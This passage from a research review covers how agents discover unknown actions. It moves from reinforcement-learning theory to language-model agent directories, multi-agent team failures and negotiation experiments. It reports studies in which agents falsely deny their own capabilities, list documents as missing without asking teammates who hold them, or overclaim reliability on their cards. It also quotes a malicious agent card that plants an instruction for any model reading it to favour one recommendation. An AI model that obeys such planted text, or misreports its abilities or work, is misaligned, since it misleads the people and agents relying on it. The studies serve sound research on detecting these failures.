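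In the third case, the sum is only about 0.64, and the agent fails even if it knows how many actions are missing and what they would earn. Similarly, a mathematician can know what a proof would be worth without having the proof.

How fast the sum grows also determines how long learning takes. If the sum over the first *T* tries grows at least as fast as some multiple of ln *T*, the agent can learn in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of quantities such as the number of states and actions and the accuracy required. If the sum grows only like ln(ln *T*), learning can take exponential time.

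To halve the risk of a miss, the agent needs 69 more tries if D = 0.01, and about twice as many tries in total if D = 1/(*t* + 1). If the sum grows like ln(ln *T*), it needs roughly the square of the previous number, so 1,000 tries would become a million.

The algorithm that achieves near-optimal play is URMAX. It builds on RMAX, a 2002 method for agents that know all their actions but not what the actions do. RMAX assumes that any action it has not tried often enough earns the highest possible reward, so the agent keeps trying unfamiliar actions until it has enough data. URMAX adds these steps:

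1. It treats "explore" as another unfamiliar action in every state.
2. It explores a state until the discovery probabilities for its tries add up to at least ln(4*N*/*δ*), where *N* is the number of states and *δ* is the overall risk of failure that the user accepts.
3. It then sets the reward for exploring that state to minus infinity, so the agent never explores there again.
4. It starts with low guesses for the number of states, the number of actions and the highest reward, and keeps raising them. Between rounds, it follows its best policy for long enough to keep the average reward high.

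With one state and *δ* = 0.2, URMAX explores until the probabilities of discovery add up to ln 20, or about 3. If D = 0.01, that takes 300 tries and leaves a 5% chance of a miss, as in the table. If D = 1/(*t* + 1), it takes 30 tries, although 19 would be enough to reduce the chance of a miss to 5%.

URMAX needs to know D, though not how many actions there are. This requirement is hard to meet, because an agent that cannot describe what it is looking for will seldom know its chances of finding it. If the true chances are lower than the agent assumes, it stops searching too early. Polynomial time can also be very long. In the Diplomacy position where a random draw finds one of the two key moves about once in a million tries, an agent would need about three million draws to reduce the risk of missing both to 5%.

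The theorems also assume that hidden actions do not become harder to find when there are more of them. Halpern and colleagues use D(*j*, *t*) = 1/(*t* + *j*) to show what can happen when this assumption fails. With 900 hidden actions, an agent would have a 90% chance of finding none of them in 100 searches, so 100 failed searches do not show that there is nothing left to find. If the agent knows an upper limit on the number of actions, it can work out how long to search. Without one, it can never safely stop, and the actions it has missed may be worth many times more than those it knows.

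### Asking an expert

When discovery is too unlikely, Halpern and colleagues advise a robot's designer to have engineers supply the actions. Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, let an agent get this help while it learns. Their agent describes each state with a set of variables, such as whether it is raining. At the start it is unaware of some variables as well as some actions, and it learns about them from an expert in three ways:

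- **Better actions.** If the agent has been doing badly, the expert tells it that a different action would have been better in the last step. The agent may never have heard of that action.
- **Conflicting advice.** Suppose the expert recommends an umbrella over a sun hat one day and the reverse the next. An agent that is unaware of rain may see no difference between the two days. It therefore asks which variable differed, and the expert names one.
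- **Unexplained rewards.** If no rule based on the variables it knows can account for its rewards, the agent asks for another variable that affects them.

The expert says only "in the last step" because a full description of the state might list many variables that are new to the agent. The agent can misunderstand such vague advice, and it learns from the resulting conflict that a variable is missing.

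Innes and Lascarides prove that the agent's average shortfall from the best possible result eventually drops to a level the expert tolerates, whatever the agent was aware of at first. They assume that every variable matters to the best policy in some situation and that this policy always finishes the task.

They tested the method on two standard simulated problems. In the smaller one, a robot fetches coffee and may get wet on the way. The problem has six yes-or-no variables and four actions, which make 256 combinations of state and action. The robot started aware of only one action, "move", and one variable, whether its owner had coffee. Over 50 runs of 1,000 steps, it converged on the best policy.

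The larger problem was a factory with 14 variables, 14 actions and 774,144 combinations, in which the agent shapes, paints and connects parts. The agent began with one variable and four actions, as though connecting the parts were the only goal. Over 20 runs of 10,000 steps each, it again converged on the best behaviour. Each run had about one step for every 77 combinations, so the agent could not have tried them all.

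In both problems, an agent that kept what it had already learned whenever it made a discovery did better than one that started again. When the agent discovers a variable, it has no record of that variable's past values, so it discards its old counts but uses the probabilities it had estimated from them as its starting assumptions.

A more tolerant expert left more gaps in the agent's knowledge. In the coffee problem, the agent with the most tolerant expert typically never learned that it could fetch an umbrella. This made little difference to its reward, but in the factory problem the expert's tolerance had a larger effect on how fast the agent learned.

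Innes and Lascarides assume that the expert knows the whole problem, never makes a mistake and always wants to help, and they put no limit on how much advice the agent can receive. Auster and Pavoni's expert would violate the assumption that the expert wants to help, because it hides moderate options so that a principal will permit more extreme ones.

### What players learn from each other's moves

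An agent can also discover moves by seeing others use them. Schipper's *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* has an example in which a manager can do a job herself or delegate it. She knows of two of the worker's options, and delegating is better for her in both cases. The worker has a third option, which gives him 10 and leaves her with 0, so he takes it. Having seen it, she does the job herself the next time.

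Existing theories of games with unawareness treat the first round as an equilibrium. Schipper objects that it cannot last, because playing it changes how the manager sees the game. He describes such changes as a discovery process:

1. The players choose strategies that are reasonable in the games they perceive. They look only at the current round.
2. Each player adds to her picture whatever she became aware of during play.
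3. They play the revised game, and the process repeats.

Awareness never shrinks, and in a finite game there are only finitely many ways for the players to see it, so the process must end. It ends in a self-confirming game, where play reveals nothing new. Schipper proves that every finite game has a process of this kind that leads to a self-confirming equilibrium, which must meet three conditions:

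- No player's awareness changes during play.
- Each player's choices are rational given what she believes about the others.
- What she observes agrees with those beliefs.

The players can still be wrong about moves that nobody makes, and they can remain unaware of some of those moves. Double oracle, by contrast, stops only when a check of the full set of moves finds nothing better.

Halpern and Rêgo's first example shows how inefficient such an ending can be. As long as A stops, B never moves, so A never learns about "down". They can repeat this forever and get 1 each, although they could have had 2 and 3.

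An irrational move can lead to a better outcome. If A passed once by mistake, B would play "down", and from then on A would pass on purpose. Schipper gives a longer example in which one player knows of an action that would lead to the best outcome for both, but can use it only after a move that the other has no reason to make. If the other player makes that move anyway, both can settle on the better outcome. The first player would also gain by telling the other about the action, but the players cannot talk in this game.

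A player can sometimes reveal a move by using it. In another of Schipper's examples, the first player can either take a payoff of 2 and stay out or join a game in which the two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. The second player does not know that the first can stay out. If they play twice, the first player stays out in round one so that the second learns of this option. When the first player joins in round two, the second can tell from the rejected option which outcome the first wants, as Bob could tell what Ann wanted when she kept her car. The second player then goes along with it.

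A player who suspects that there are actions he is unaware of has a reason to experiment. Schipper sketches a game in which both players always receive the same payoff. The first player can end the game at once for 4 each, or continue and choose a safe move that seems to yield 3 each. Continuing this way would let the other player use a better action that the first is unaware of. If the first player suspects that such an action exists and expects it to be good, he continues and discovers it.

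Experimenting is more worthwhile when the game will be repeated. Suppose A, in Halpern and Rêgo's game, thinks there is a probability *q* that B has a reply A does not know about and would use it, giving A 2. If there is no such reply, A loses 1 by passing once, but if there is one, A gains 1 in this round and in every later round. With a single round, passing is worthwhile only if *q* is above 1/2, but with ten rounds it is worthwhile if *q* is above 1/11. Schipper's players do not make this calculation because they care only about the current round, and he leaves a full theory of experimentation to future work.

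He also assumes that a player who discovers an outcome knows what it is worth to her by the end of the round. This is often unrealistic. Schipper notes that Röntgen did not immediately realise that the X-rays he had discovered were harmful.

### Learning when the set of actions keeps changing

The models so far assume a fixed set of actions to discover, but in open agent systems the set changes while the agents work. *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of openness. Agents can join or leave, tasks can appear or disappear, and an agent's own capabilities, preferences or goals can change. Each kind breaks assumptions that learning methods rely on. For example, when an agent leaves partway through, its contribution to the result becomes harder to determine.

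Many learning programs have one output for each action, so they cannot handle a new action without retraining. Designers can add spare outputs and block those not in use, but this limits how many actions there can be. *PLATO* (Saleh Abadi, Soh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit in a simulation of firefighting, where each new fire adds the action of fighting it. The program summarises the current team, scores that summary against a description of each fire, and turns the scores into probabilities of fighting each fire or doing nothing. It therefore always has one more output than there are fires.

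Saleh Abadi and colleagues trained and tested PLATO on grids of up to four by four cells. They report that it performed well and that its results on grid sizes it had not trained on were more consistent than those of the leading alternatives.

A related problem is that teams often train with a critic, a program that sees the whole situation and judges how well things are going, but have to act without it later. *TANDEM* (Saleh Abadi, Eck and colleagues, 2026) makes two estimates of whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, one from the full situation and one from what the agent itself can see. It trains the agent on the agent's own view when the estimates agree and brings in the full view when they conflict.

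TANDEM had the highest average score in eight of nine test settings. Only two of the nine had changing sets of agents and tasks. In one, it scored 290.1 against 284.5 for the best of six other methods. In the other, where fires spread and started at higher rates, it scored 306.6 against 315.3, a difference that was not statistically significant. Each score comes from one training run tested on 100 simulated worlds, so the results do not show how much scores would vary between training runs.

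Neither method requires agents to discover their actions. PLATO assumes that:

- the agent can observe the relevant features of every task it might choose, such as a fire's location and size
- each task comes with exactly one action, and the agent can always do nothing instead.

The model behind TANDEM assumes that every agent receives an exact list of the actions available to it at each step. Noise can distort the agent's other observations but not this list. In the terms of Halpern and colleagues, discovery is certain and takes no effort, so the agents only have to learn which of the listed actions to choose.

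Both studies leave changes in the agents' own capabilities to future work, so no firefighter gains a new ability that it or its teammates would have to notice. In TANDEM's two open firefighting settings, an agent can see where its teammate is but not how much fire suppressant the teammate has left, so it cannot always tell whether the teammate can still fight a fire.

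## Do language-model agents notice what other agents can do?

Language-model agents usually learn about each other from text. A directory names the agents they can reach, a short description of each one lists its skills, and messages can provide more detail. An agent may still miss what another can do because the description omits it, or because the agent never reads the description or asks.

### What an agent card contains

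Many agents describe themselves using the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol. Each agent publishes an agent card, a machine-readable description of what it can do for other agents, at a fixed address on its website. Google published the protocol in April 2025, and the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts it, says more than 150 organisations support it.

Another agent can fetch the card from there, receive it from the people who set the agent up, or look it up in a registry. The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery* notes that the protocol defines no standard interface for registries, so each can work differently. Google Cloud's *Call an agent using its registry A2A endpoint* explains how an agent can look up another's address in Google's registry and then call it. An agent can search a registry before a task begins or, as the IETF's *AI Agent Discovery* (2026) describes, during the task when a need comes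 up. Searching during the task works only if the agent realises it needs something.

In version 1.0 of the protocol, a card has 14 fields, eight of them compulsory (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026, *We Have All the Cards*). The compulsory fields cover the agent's name, description, version, connections, technical features, input and output formats, and skills. Each skill has its own name and description, and may include sample requests. A language model reads this text to decide whether to send the agent a task. Descriptions of single tools similarly give a name, a purpose and the input format.

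These formats describe how to request a service but not how well it works. Mittal (2026) points out in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* that they have no field for how often the agent succeeds, when it performs worse, what evidence supports the claim, or when that evidence expires. For instance, a card can list "summarise indemnification clauses" as a skill but has no standard place to note that accuracy drops in long contracts. Some omissions are deliberate. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists "opaque execution" among its principles, meaning that agents cooperate without revealing their plans or how their tools work.

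A publisher can cryptographically sign a card to prove who issued it and that nobody has altered it, but the card's claims can still be false.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues searched 36.1 million internet domains for real cards and found 310 valid ones. Their search could not reach private registries, so it doesn't measure how many agents use A2A. Two people read every card and judged 282 harmless, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card advertised a crypto-analysis agent and included an instruction to any model reading it that "Einstein should be the top recommendation".

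Language models can screen cards for such text, with mixed results. GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 doubtful cards and 14 of the 282 harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged all 28 doubtful cards but also almost half of the harmless ones. Neither the human readers nor the models checked whether the agents could do what their cards claimed.

### Agents that ask nobody

A good directory is no help to an agent that ignores it. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied how agents behave when each works for a different principal and holds things that the others cannot see. The team, led by researchers at Salesforce, recorded more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios in eight families:

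| Interests | Family | Scenarios | What agents hold privately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Legal work | 224 | Documents |
| Shared | Customer records | 48 | Records |
| Shared | Risk management | 19 | Web access or a password |
| Shared | A company whose team grows | 83 | Background knowledge |
| Mixed | Software engineering | 46 | Rules and parts of the data |
| Mixed | Security incidents | 10 | Evidence, or orders to hide it |
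| Opposed | Commerce | 32 | Prices, stock and policies |
| Opposed | Contract negotiation | 26 | Prices and performance figures |

Each agent combined a model with a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and runs it step by step. The harnesses were Claude Code (with Opus 5 or Sonnet 5), Codex (with GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.6 Terra) and Cursor (with Grok 4.6). Each agent ran in a sealed container with its own files and tools. Agents could list the other agents and their advertised capabilities, message them and wait for replies. One agent, the lead, filed the final result. The researchers designed each task so that no agent could complete it alone.

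The researchers classified the failures in three passes. First, software tagged events such as a directory lookup or an unanswered request. The researchers then annotated the runs and merged their labels until no new ones emerged, which left 20 kinds of failure. Finally, they checked the agents' most important claims against logs of what happened in each container. Without the logs, an observer could not tell whether an agent that reported having no access to something was mistaken or lying.

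Lead agents often contacted nobody, although they had access to the directory. In one legal task, a Codex lead had to compare expert estimates of market shares. It contacted none of its three colleagues and listed an expert's report under "Not reviewed because not provided". The technical specialist in the directory had that report, and the financial analyst had a spreadsheet that the lead also listed as missing.

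The transcripts suggest at least two causes. A Claude lead preparing a notice to preserve evidence had read the directory but dismissed its four colleagues as "peer specialists with no role in this deliverable". It was aware of the agents but wrong about what they could contribute. In 46 runs, the Codex lead sent no messages and never mentioned the other agents. This fits unawareness in the strict sense, but the transcripts would look the same if the leads had considered the other agents and dismissed them without comment.

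These leads often knew that a document was missing. A Codex lead working on a fee letter wrote that the commitment letter was absent and planned its draft around the gap. The communications analyst had the commitment letter, but asking a colleague does not appear among the options the lead weighed.

The wording of the task best predicted whether leads contacted their colleagues. Leads tended to write to them when the assignment named the documents those colleagues held, and tended not to when it didn't. In one exception, a Codex lead noticed that its assignment referred to eight attached documents while its folder contained four, and asked a colleague for the rest. The advertised descriptions and the size of the directory also affected contact. In the growing company, adding new specialists often disrupted a working division of labor.

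The simplest remedy is to name in the task what each agent holds, but the task's writer must already know this, which is rarely possible when the agents belong to different organisations. Cards could list holdings instead, but a law firm may be unable to publish even the titles of its client's documents. A harness could also make the lead ask every agent in the directory before it reports something as missing. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest fixing silent leads in the model or the harness, and dependence on wording in the protocol or the model, but they did not test any of these remedies.

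More messages would bring their own problems. Leads often filed their work before a colleague had replied, and this became more common in larger teams. In another run of the market-share task, a Cursor lead wrote to the specialist who held the expert's report but filed before the specialist's assessment arrived. Some agents also asked colleagues about documents that only the agent asking had. A colleague can correct this quickly by replying with an exact list of what it holds, and several did.

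The usual scores barely reflect these failures. The Codex lead that wrongly said the expert's report was missing scored 0.75 out of 1, and another lead that contacted nobody scored 0.91. Graders gave credit for points covered in the final document, so a long document could score well without anyone's help. Within a scenario, runs in which the lead reached every specialist scored higher, but the difference shrank when the researchers compared only leads with the same harness. Perhaps the scores measure cooperation badly, as the researchers believe, or perhaps some of the tasks needed less cooperation than they intended.

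The study shows that these failures happen in several systems, but not how common they are, partly because nearly half of its scenarios are legal tasks. The researchers ran each company's models in a matching harness (the software around the model), so they cannot separate the effects of the two. They also relied partly on AI agents to tag the runs and may have missed failures that those agents overlooked. They make no claim about how failure rates compare between systems.

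### Agents that deny what they can do

Asking another agent what it can do does not help if that agent is wrong about its own abilities. In one set of tasks, agents had to report the result of the 2026 football World Cup final, which took place after their training data ended. In one run, a Cursor agent was the only member of its team that could reach the web. After the container blocked its built-in browsing tool twice, the agent told its colleague that it could not look anything up. It never tried a request from the command line, which would have worked. A Codex agent in the same position sent one and found that Spain had beaten Argentina 1–0.

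In these teams of four, every run succeeded when only the Codex agent had web access, but 67% did when only the Cursor agent had it. The samples are tiny. The 33% success rate for teams without web access reflects one successful run, which implies that those teams had only three runs.

That single success came from an option the researchers had not foreseen. A Codex agent could still reach the service that ran its own model, and that service searches the web on request. The researchers' account of which agents had web access was therefore incomplete, which shows that designers can describe an agent as having limits it does not have.

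False denials of a capability spread because other agents accept them. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent fetched a source again or repeated a query to check another agent's factual claim. In one team, two agents exchanged reports of failure and concluded that the whole team had no internet access. The conclusion was correct, but a team would reach it even if one member had access without realising it.

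Agents made reliable checks only when the procedure required them. In a software release, one agent ran a fixed numerical comparison on another's work, rejected it, and approved a later version that matched exactly. A similar test could check whether an agent's card correctly describes what it can do, provided the test tries every way the agent has of doing a task. A test that only asked the Cursor agent to browse the web would have confirmed its mistake.

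### When honest advertising pays

The opposite error, claiming too much, can be profitable. Mittal compares agent cards to the used cars in George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of markets with hidden quality. Only sellers know which cars are defective, or "lemons", so buyers offer an average price. Owners of good cars then withdraw, and the average quality falls.

In Mittal's model, each agent knows whether it is reliable or unreliable, but callers see only its card. An agent earns more when callers believe it is more reliable. Suppose half the agents are reliable and succeed 92% of the time, while the other half succeed 55% of the time. Since claims cost nothing, unreliable agents copy the reliable ones' cards, and callers' best estimate for every agent is the average, 73.5%. An agent that pays for better software or testing earns no more than one that doesn't, so no agent invests, and reliability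 falls to 55%. A good agent has no standard way to prove its quality on its card, unlike the computer seller who could prove that a feature existed.

A credential that is harder for unreliable agents to earn can prevent the collapse. It might require passing a test whose answers the caller already knows. Let *g* be what an unreliable agent gains by passing as reliable. Let *c*_H be the cost of the credential to a reliable agent, and *c*_H + *c* the cost to an unreliable one. Honest advertising is then stable if two conditions hold:

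- *c*_H ≤ *g*, so that a reliable agent finds the credential worth earning.
- *c*_H + *c* > *g*, so that an unreliable agent does not find it worth faking.

If earnings equal perceived reliability, *g* is 0.92 − 0.55 = 0.37. A credential that costs a reliable agent 0.10 must therefore cost an unreliable one more than 0.37. When the credential costs reliable agents nothing, the conditions reduce to *c* > *g*.

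Reputation can partly deter overclaiming, because an agent caught doing it loses future business. Mittal estimates the expected loss at about *δpg*/(1 − *δ*), where *g* is the gain from overclaiming, *p* is the chance of being caught in each period, and *δ* is how much the agent values the next period relative to the present one. If *δ* is 0.9, the loss is 9*pg*, which exceeds the gain only when *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. That rate would be hard to reach for callers like those in the Salesforce-led study, which never rechecked a factual claim on their own initiative. Protocols or outside testers would have to catch the errors instead.

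Overclaiming matters more when agents pass work to one another. If three agents each do their part correctly 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the whole chain is correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). A check that catches half of the errors at each step would raise this to about 79%. The errors may not be independent, since many agents share training data. Whatever the correlation, the unchecked chain is correct at least 55% of the time, because the chance that at least one agent fails is no more than 45% (3 × 15%). It is correct at most 85% of the time, which happens when the three agents always fail together.

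Mittal proposes cards that state a success rate, the test that produced it, the test date, the model version, and an expiry date. Callers could add their own test questions or rely on signed results from independent testers. Mittal's paper is an analysis and reports no new measurements. In its simulation, the market collapses without credentials and recovers when *c* exceeds *g*, but Mittal chose the success rates and costs, so the simulation only illustrates the theorems.

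The model also fits deliberate overclaiming better than honest error, because its agents know their own quality and exaggerate when it benefits them. Mittal is mainly concerned with agents that are confidently wrong and believe their own cards. Penalties cannot deter agents that don't know they are overclaiming, but tests can still expose them if callers have tasks with answers they can check.

### Does it help to model a partner?

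An agent may know what its partner can do and still coordinate badly. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) list wrong assumptions about other agents' knowledge, goals or behaviour as one of six main ways teams fail, even within a single organisation. Designers have often responded by prompting agents to reason about their partners. Experiments in 2026 found that this can improve coordination or make it worse.

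One difficulty is choosing how deeply to reason about a partner. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), two agents repeatedly chose between A and B. They scored 5 points each if they chose differently and nothing if they chose the same. Both knew all the options and payoffs. A level-0 agent does not model its partner's reasoning, a level-1 agent assumes its partner is level 0, and a level-2 agent assumes its partner is level 1.

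Suppose both agents chose A last time, and a level-0 agent picks the opposite of its partner's last choice. Two level-0 agents both switch to B and score nothing. Two level-1 agents each expect the other to switch, so both stay with A and also score nothing. A level-0 agent and a level-1 agent succeed, because the first switches to B and the second expects this and stays with A.

The results followed this pattern. When the agents saw only the partner's previous choice, pairs one level apart scored the maximum of 75 points, and all other pairs scored 0. In a cooking game, pairs one level apart needed 44 to 51 steps on average, while the others needed 84 to 100. As a remedy, Mu and colleagues built an agent that tracks which level best predicts its partner's choices and adapts to it. They report that it coordinated well with different kinds of partner.

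Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, compared prediction with simply giving agents more information. Two language-model agents, one controlling a robot and the other a simulated human, did household tasks such as moving plates to the kitchen. They could not talk. The researchers switched three aids on and off in every combination:

- **Partner's state.** When the agents are in the same room, each sees what the other is doing, such as picking up an apple.
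- **Object knowledge.** When they are in the same room, the agents pool what they know about where objects are.
- **Prediction.** Before choosing its own action, each agent has to predict its partner's next one.

They ran each combination with four models on 1,000 tasks. The table gives the results for DeepSeek V3.2, which had the highest success rate. Wasted effort measures how much the agents moved objects unnecessarily. The last two columns are for runs without prediction.

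| Information shared | Success without prediction | Success with prediction | Wasted effort | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 75.2% | 38.2% | 3,857 |
| Object knowledge | 82.2% | 75.6% | 34.8% | 2,951 |
| Partner's state | 83.6% | 78.4% | 28.1% | 3,112 |
| Both | 82.4% | 80.0% | 27.5% | 2,794 |

Sharing information hardly changed how often DeepSeek succeeded, but it helped the model work faster and with less wasted effort. Seeing the partner's state reduced wasted effort for all four models. Requiring a prediction lowered success in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and shared information. Each combination had only one run, so a difference of a point or two is weak evidence on its own, but chance would rarely produce such a one-sided pattern.

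The prediction condition is directly relevant to awareness of a partner's options because its instructions also described every type of action the partner could take. The robot had nine types and the human had 14, including cleaning and filling objects, which the robot could not do. The agents did worse despite having this list. The experiment did not test the list and the predictions separately, so the list may have helped a little while having to predict did more harm.

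The predictions were also poor. Even with complete knowledge of the house and its objects, the two Llama models tested this way correctly predicted the type of the partner's next action less than half the time. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that an agent may leave a task undone when it wrongly expects its partner to do it. None of the four models was a leading one in late 2026, and predicting might do less harm in a model that does it better.

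The weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, did worse with object knowledge alone (54.3% of tasks completed) than with no sharing (60.9%), and slightly better with both kinds of information (62.3%). The pooled knowledge was not labelled with its source. The researchers suspect that the model could not connect an object's new position with its partner's actions, and suggest adding such labels. They have not tested this.

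An agent can correctly infer what its partner is doing and still fail to act on it. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) compared two agents in a cooking game. They inferred what a partner was doing about equally well, with accuracies of 0.79 and 0.78 in an open kitchen. But the second agent chose or continued an unhelpful task at 41% of the decision points that counted towards this measure, compared with 20% for the first.

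The first agent does better because it replans when its partner does something unexpected. It keeps a probability for each skill that its partner might be using, such as chopping or washing. If the agent has held a stable, confident best guess and the partner does something unlikely under it, the agent stops and makes a new plan. With one group of partners in the open kitchen, it scored an average of 1,533 points with two such interruptions per game. Agents that replanned on simpler triggers scored about as much, but with 43 to 169 interruptions per game. The scores varied widely between games, and the benefit was small in a kitchen where neither cook could finish a dish alone.

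This agent considers only a fixed list of skills that its designers wrote. If the partner does something not on the list, the agent may notice that its guess is wrong and replan, but it can only replace that guess with another listed skill. Goel and colleagues leave the discovery of new skills to future work.

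## Which options do language-model agents overlook when they bargain and trade?

Language-model agents that bargain and trade can miss a good deal in three ways. An agent may never generate the better option. It may fail to examine an option that is available, say in a list of search results. Or it may know of the option and not use it. Only the first is unawareness in the strict sense, but all three can lead to the same poor deal.

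### A trade that an even split hides

Suppose Ann and Bob have to divide 100 units of A and 100 units of B. Each unit of A is worth 2 points to Ann and 1 to Bob, and each unit of B is worth 1 to Ann and 2 to Bob. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, use these values to test language-model agents.

| Agreement | Ann's points | Bob's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
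| They split A and B evenly | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Ann gets 60 of A and 40 of B, Bob gets the rest | 160 | 160 | 320 |
| Ann gets all of A, Bob gets all of B | 200 | 200 | 400 |

Splitting everything evenly gives each of them 50 points less than the better agreement, though it looks fair. They won't find the better agreement if they bargain over one issue at a time. Starting from the even split, moving 10 units of A to Ann would give her 20 points and take 10 from Bob, so Bob refuses. Moving 10 units of B to Bob would give him 20 points and take 10 from Ann, so Ann refuses. If one proposal contains both moves, each of them gains 10 points. A proposal like this, which trades one issue against another, is called a package deal.

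Ann can't be certain Bob would like the swap. If he valued A and B as she does, he would lose 10 points by giving up 10 units of A for 10 of B. But he can refuse, so she risks little by asking.

If they settle for the even split, the cause could be any of the three failures:

| Failure | What happens in this bargain | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Never generated | Neither of them thinks of trading A for B | The trade appears nowhere in their messages or reasoning, and they accept it once someone suggests it |
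| Not examined | The trade is on a list of possible agreements, but they stop reading too early | A record of what each of them opened or asked about |
| Not used | Ann knows that Bob prefers B and settles for half of each anyway | She can state the better option and still chooses a worse one |

Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 negotiations per condition with each of two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout. The values varied between runs, and the agents were told to keep their own values private. For the two models, the deals reached in free text averaged 75% and 76% of the highest possible total. An even split in the example above also gives 75%.

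In a structured version, every offer had to state a share of each issue in a standard format. The average rose to 84% for Llama 4 Scout and hardly changed for the smaller model. The structured version also imposed a turn order and fixed message types, so the gain may not come from having both issues in one offer. These results cover only the final agreements, so they don't show whether the agents never thought of a better trade or thought of one and dropped it.

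### Businesses that the customer's agent never asks

The options that an agent examines before it chooses make up its consideration set. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, studied these sets in an artificial market built at Microsoft. In the larger version, 100 customers and 300 businesses each had a language-model agent. One market sold Mexican food and another sold contractors' services. A purchase went as follows:

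1. The customer's agent searched and received a list of business names and descriptions.
2. It sent messages to the businesses it chose, to ask about items, prices and amenities such as parking.
3. Businesses replied with proposals, and the agent paid for one.

A customer's gain was the value of having the request met, minus the price paid. Bansal and colleagues set the value at twice the average price of the requested items, or zero if any requested item or amenity was missing. For example, if the items cost $20 on average, a customer who paid $18 for a complete order gained $22, while one who paid $18 for the same order at a restaurant without the requested parking lost $18. Consumer welfare was the sum of these gains over all customers.

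When the agents received the three best-matching businesses directly, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. So they could ask questions and choose well from a short, good list. Bansal and colleagues then had the agents use an ordinary keyword search and raised the number of results from 3 to 100. In the restaurant market, welfare fell by these amounts:

| Model | Fall in consumer welfare |
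|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.4% |

GPT-4o had the smallest fall of the models tested. An agent could have avoided any loss by ignoring the extra results.

Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses, however many the search returned. The other businesses were on the list, but the agents did not examine them by sending a message. Gemini 2.5 Flash messaged every business on its list, but contacting more businesses was not associated with better results. Bansal and colleagues suspect that some models are better than others at guessing whom to contact. They also suggest that conversations with unsuitable businesses fill up the model's input and bring in poor early offers. The fall in welfare therefore reflects both failures to examine businesses and failures to choose well among those examined, and the totals don't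 show how much each contributed.

The agents tended to accept the first proposal they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues reported that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, larger than that of any other competitive factor they measured. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first proposal. GPT-4.1 had a weaker preference in the contractor market, choosing the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5.

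An agent that pays for the first offer doesn't examine the later ones, even if it asked for them. Stopping early can make sense when waiting has a downside, but the study's welfare measure did not penalize waiting. A business in such a market would gain more from replying faster than from lowering its prices. However, the figures count how often each proposal won, so they don't show how much customers lost by not waiting. A marketplace could remove the advantage of speed by holding all proposals until a deadline and delivering them together, but Bansal and colleagues did not test this.

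The order of the search results mattered much less. When three businesses differed only in their place on the list, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often, but the small model Qwen3-4B picked the third business 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors.

### Knowing what the other side wants

An agent that knows what the other side values has most of what it needs to build a package deal. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use this knowledge. A buyer agent and a seller agent negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, model, warranty and delivery date. Each had its own randomly drawn priorities. In some runs, one or both also received a ranked list of the other's priorities, with advice to demand something in return for every concession.

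The table shows the results for Qwen3-235B, with 100 negotiations per row. A score of 0 means the agent would have done equally well by walking away, and a score of 1 means it got its ideal deal.

| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Only the buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Only the seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
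| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the information, the buyer gained 0.069, well beyond the margin of error. The seller's loss of 0.044 is less certain, but there is no sign that the seller gained. With another model, DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016.

The agents had taken in the information. Before the first offer, one informed buyer wrote in its private reasoning that the seller wanted a higher price, a sedan and annual service, and cared little about the trade-in value. Midway through the negotiation, more than 70% of what informed buyers had written about the seller's main priorities was correct.

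Agents got little in return for moving their offers towards what they thought the other side wanted. Those same offers usually did no better, or did worse, on the agents' own top priorities. Sellers who conceded on the model or the interior got about the same price, within $1,000 on average, as sellers who got their way on those terms. The final price was much more closely related to the first price mentioned than to either side's priorities. The instructions may have encouraged concessions, since they told both agents that making a deal was important and that any deal above their walk-away point was better than none.

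The agents therefore knew the other side's priorities but did not use them well. They may have overlooked the package deals that those priorities made possible. Cosentino and colleagues tested this by making both agents fill in a plan before every offer. The plan named a term to concede and a term to demand, and combined them in a sentence of the form "I'll give them this if they give me that".

Requiring these packages did not improve the agreements. An agreement is efficient if neither side could do better without the other doing worse. When both agents knew each other's priorities, the average distance from the nearest efficient agreement was 0.053 without the plan and 0.058 with it. The share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%, but with 100 negotiations in each group, that could be chance. Knowing each other's priorities did help the two sides jointly, since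 the average distance without the plan was larger, at 0.084, when neither agent knew them.

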